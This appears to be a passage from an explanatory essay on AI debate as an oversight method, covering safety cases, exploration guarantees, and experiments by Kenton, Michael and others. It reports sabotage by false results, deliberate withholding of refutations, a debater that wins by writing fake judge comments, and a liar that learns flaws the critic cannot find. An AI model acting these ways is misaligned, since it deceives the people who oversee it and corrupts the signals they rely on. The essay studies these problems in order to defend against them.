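Trainers could avoid these problems by freezing Bob at intervals and having him write separate objections to the same arguments. But if they froze him 50 times and each time collected 1,000 objections to each of 100 arguments, they would have five million objections to sort.

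Even then, the estimate would describe only what Bob is likely to write now. Wells and colleagues point out that sampling a model many times reveals only behavior it already shows reasonably often, whereas reinforcement learning can gradually build up behavior the original model would almost never have shown. So if Bob rarely writes anything new, trainers still don't know whether more or better training would teach him to find the flaws he misses.

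### The exploration guarantee

Buhl and colleagues need an answer to this question for their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. Their argument depends on four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, where neither side could do much better by changing its strategy.
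2. In such an equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. This share stays small while the company uses the agent, because training continues.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few mistakes.

The exploration guarantee supports claim 1. To establish that claim, developers have to show that good strategies exist for models with realistic computing power, that training has levelled off, and that it hasn't levelled off while much better strategies remain undiscovered. They can observe the levelling off directly. Kenton and colleagues had versions of Alice and Bob from different stages of training play each other, and found no consistent improvement in either after about 40% of the training steps. But their side experiment with the true answers showed that Bob hadn't reached the limit of his ability.

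A model might also deliberately withhold refutations so that training doesn't reinforce them, which Buhl and colleagues consider the main threat to this part of their argument.

They propose six possible sources of evidence that a model isn't missing much better strategies. Developers could:

- train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring;
- sample a trusted model many times, to get a minimum for what the debater should be able to find;
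- study the model's internal workings to predict whether training stopped at an equilibrium or because of poor exploration;
- analyse the structure of the model's weights for signs that some additional training data would raise its reward sharply;
- experiment on models built to explore badly, to see whether particular training methods fix the problem;
- train Bob further while keeping Alice fixed, and see whether her reward falls.

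Sampling an older, trusted model can reveal that Bob misses refutations, but can't rule it out. If the older model finds a valid refutation once in 1,000 tries and Bob never does, Bob's search is missing it. If neither finds one, both may be missing the same refutation. Training Bob further has a similar limitation, because it starts from the same Bob and may get stuck in the same place.

If Alice's reward does fall, Bob may have learned to find real flaws or to mislead the judge. Buhl and colleagues note that exploration guarantees are much more useful when developers can trust the reward. If the judge is as easily swayed as the one in Wells and colleagues' experiment, better exploration could make Bob more persuasive without making him better at finding flaws.

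None of these ideas yet provides a robust guarantee, which Buhl and colleagues call "a major gap". They expect developers will need new methods for looking inside models, but they are optimistic about the research because whether a model is missing out on reward is a more precise question than whether it has hidden goals.

### When a few mistakes are too many

Even with an exploration guarantee, the safety case would limit only the share of mistakes. If 0.1% of an agent's actions are bad, it will take ten bad actions in a run of 10,000. That limit would prevent sabotage that requires 50 bad actions, but not sabotage that requires only one. To expect no more than one bad action in a hundred such runs, developers would need an error rate of one in a million.

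A limit on the average error rate also allows mistakes to cluster. In 1,000 runs of 10,000 actions each, an error rate of 0.1% allows 10,000 bad actions, which could all fall in a single run. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every mistake is as harmful as possible, and design the agent's surroundings to limit the damage. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. Debates evaluate the agent's actions, and frequent retraining keeps it from repeating a mistake for long. They call this a low-stakes use because a few bad decisions can do only a little damage.

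As a further check on the paper, the developers train a version of the model to assess it, hold several debates, and use the paper only if it passes every time. Repeating the debate works well for a flaw that the checker finds half the time, because the checker would miss it in all ten of ten independent debates only once in 1,024 times. But if the checker is unable to find a flaw, the paper would pass all ten debates with that flaw in it.

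In a high-stakes use, a single action could cause a disaster, so developers can't wait for a mistake and then retrain the agent. Buhl and colleagues expect many uses of the most dangerous systems to be high-stakes. They suggest holding debates about possible actions before the agent takes any of them, but say they are far from confident that this would be enough.

### Whether the debater or the judge failed

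When a debate ends with the wrong verdict, the honest debater may have missed the refutation, or the judge may not have accepted it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using debates between people about science fiction stories. Both debaters could read the story, and one defended a wrong answer to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% when they questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

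The researchers then looked for the causes of the wrong verdicts, of which there were about 24. Many had more than one cause:

| What went wrong | Share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| The honest debater left out important evidence | 46% |
| The judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% |
| The dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition of the judge | 29% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% |
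| The honest debater didn't respond to the other side | 21% |

Missed refutations and judge errors were both common. Honest debaters left out important evidence in about 11 of the 154 debates (7%), counting only debates that ended with the wrong verdict. The true figure could be higher, because they may also have left out important evidence in debates where the judge was right anyway. The search was also easy, because the evidence was in a story of a few thousand words.

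When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were 78% accurate with debate and 80% accurate with a single expert. The judges thought GPT-4 was much worse than people at responding to its opponent's arguments, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debates between language models on nine tasks. Debate led to better verdicts than a single adviser assigned an answer to defend. But on tasks where the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. Three rounds of debate were no better than one, and letting debaters write four arguments and pick the most persuasive didn't help much either. The debaters may have missed the same flaws each time, or the judge may have overlooked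 good refutations, but we can't tell which from the judge's accuracy alone.

These debaters hadn't trained on debates, but training did help in the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues. Without an opponent, Alice learned to win by writing fake comments from the judge, and the judge became worse at recognising wrong answers. When Bob opposed her, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Alice's best accuracy was 72.6% without Bob and 74.7% with him, while training on the true answers achieved 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training Alice alone and training on the true answers, without using those answers.

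Bob learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of problems. When he could write as much as he liked, he won almost every debate because the judge favored long objections. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they could also have kept Bob from making a valid refutation, since a subtle flaw may take more than 150 words to explain.

Researchers disagree about whether Bob, the critic, needs to learn. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments, debate with an untrained critic worked no better than training with no critic. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, found that improving both sides was no better than improving only the solver, within their margin of error. But they improved the debaters by generating several answers and keeping the best. This method can't teach a critic to find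 flaws that it almost never finds, so their result doesn't show that training a critic is useless.

### The hopeful and the sceptical reading

An optimist about debate can point out that Bob doesn't have to catch most lies for training to discourage them. Suppose Alice wins 70% of debates when she is honest. When she lies, she wins 80% of the time if Bob misses the flaw and never if he finds it. Lying then wins more often than honesty only if Bob finds the flaw less than 12.5% of the time. If he found it half the time, many lies would go unrefuted, but Alice would still learn that honesty works better.

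Bob should also improve as models do. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) expect better debaters to produce more accurate verdicts, as long as they get better at refuting as well as arguing. The most common problem in Michael and colleagues' debates was that the honest debater left out evidence, which a more skilled debater could avoid. Kenton and colleagues' judge became much less accurate during training without Bob, and the same should have happened during debate training if Alice could easily learn to write wrong solutions with undetectable flaws.

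A sceptic would reply that 12.5% is an average, and Alice can choose her lies. Suppose again that Bob finds 62.5% of the flaws of most kinds but none of one kind. Lies with ordinary flaws win only 30% of the time, so Alice gives them up. Lies with flaws Bob never finds win 80% of the time, more often than honesty does, so training makes them more common. Once she tells no other lies, Bob's detection rate is zero, and his failure to refute her gives the judge no information. A test on the original mix of flaws would still show a detection rate of 50%.

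The experiments can't rule this out. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may have done well partly because the dishonest debaters didn't find the best strategies. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the judge could solve about two thirds of the mathematics problems on its own, so it could often catch a wrong answer that Bob had missed. It wouldn't have that advantage on the questions debate is meant for.

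The sceptic's argument depends on whether Alice can learn to produce flaws that Bob can't learn to find. Researchers could test this by collecting wrong answers that judges accept at different stages of training and giving them to critics that weren't involved in that training. If these critics find more flaws that Bob missed in answers from later stages, Alice is probably learning to exploit his blind spots. If they find few, they may have the same blind spots as Bob, so the test should begin with problems whose answers the researchers already know.
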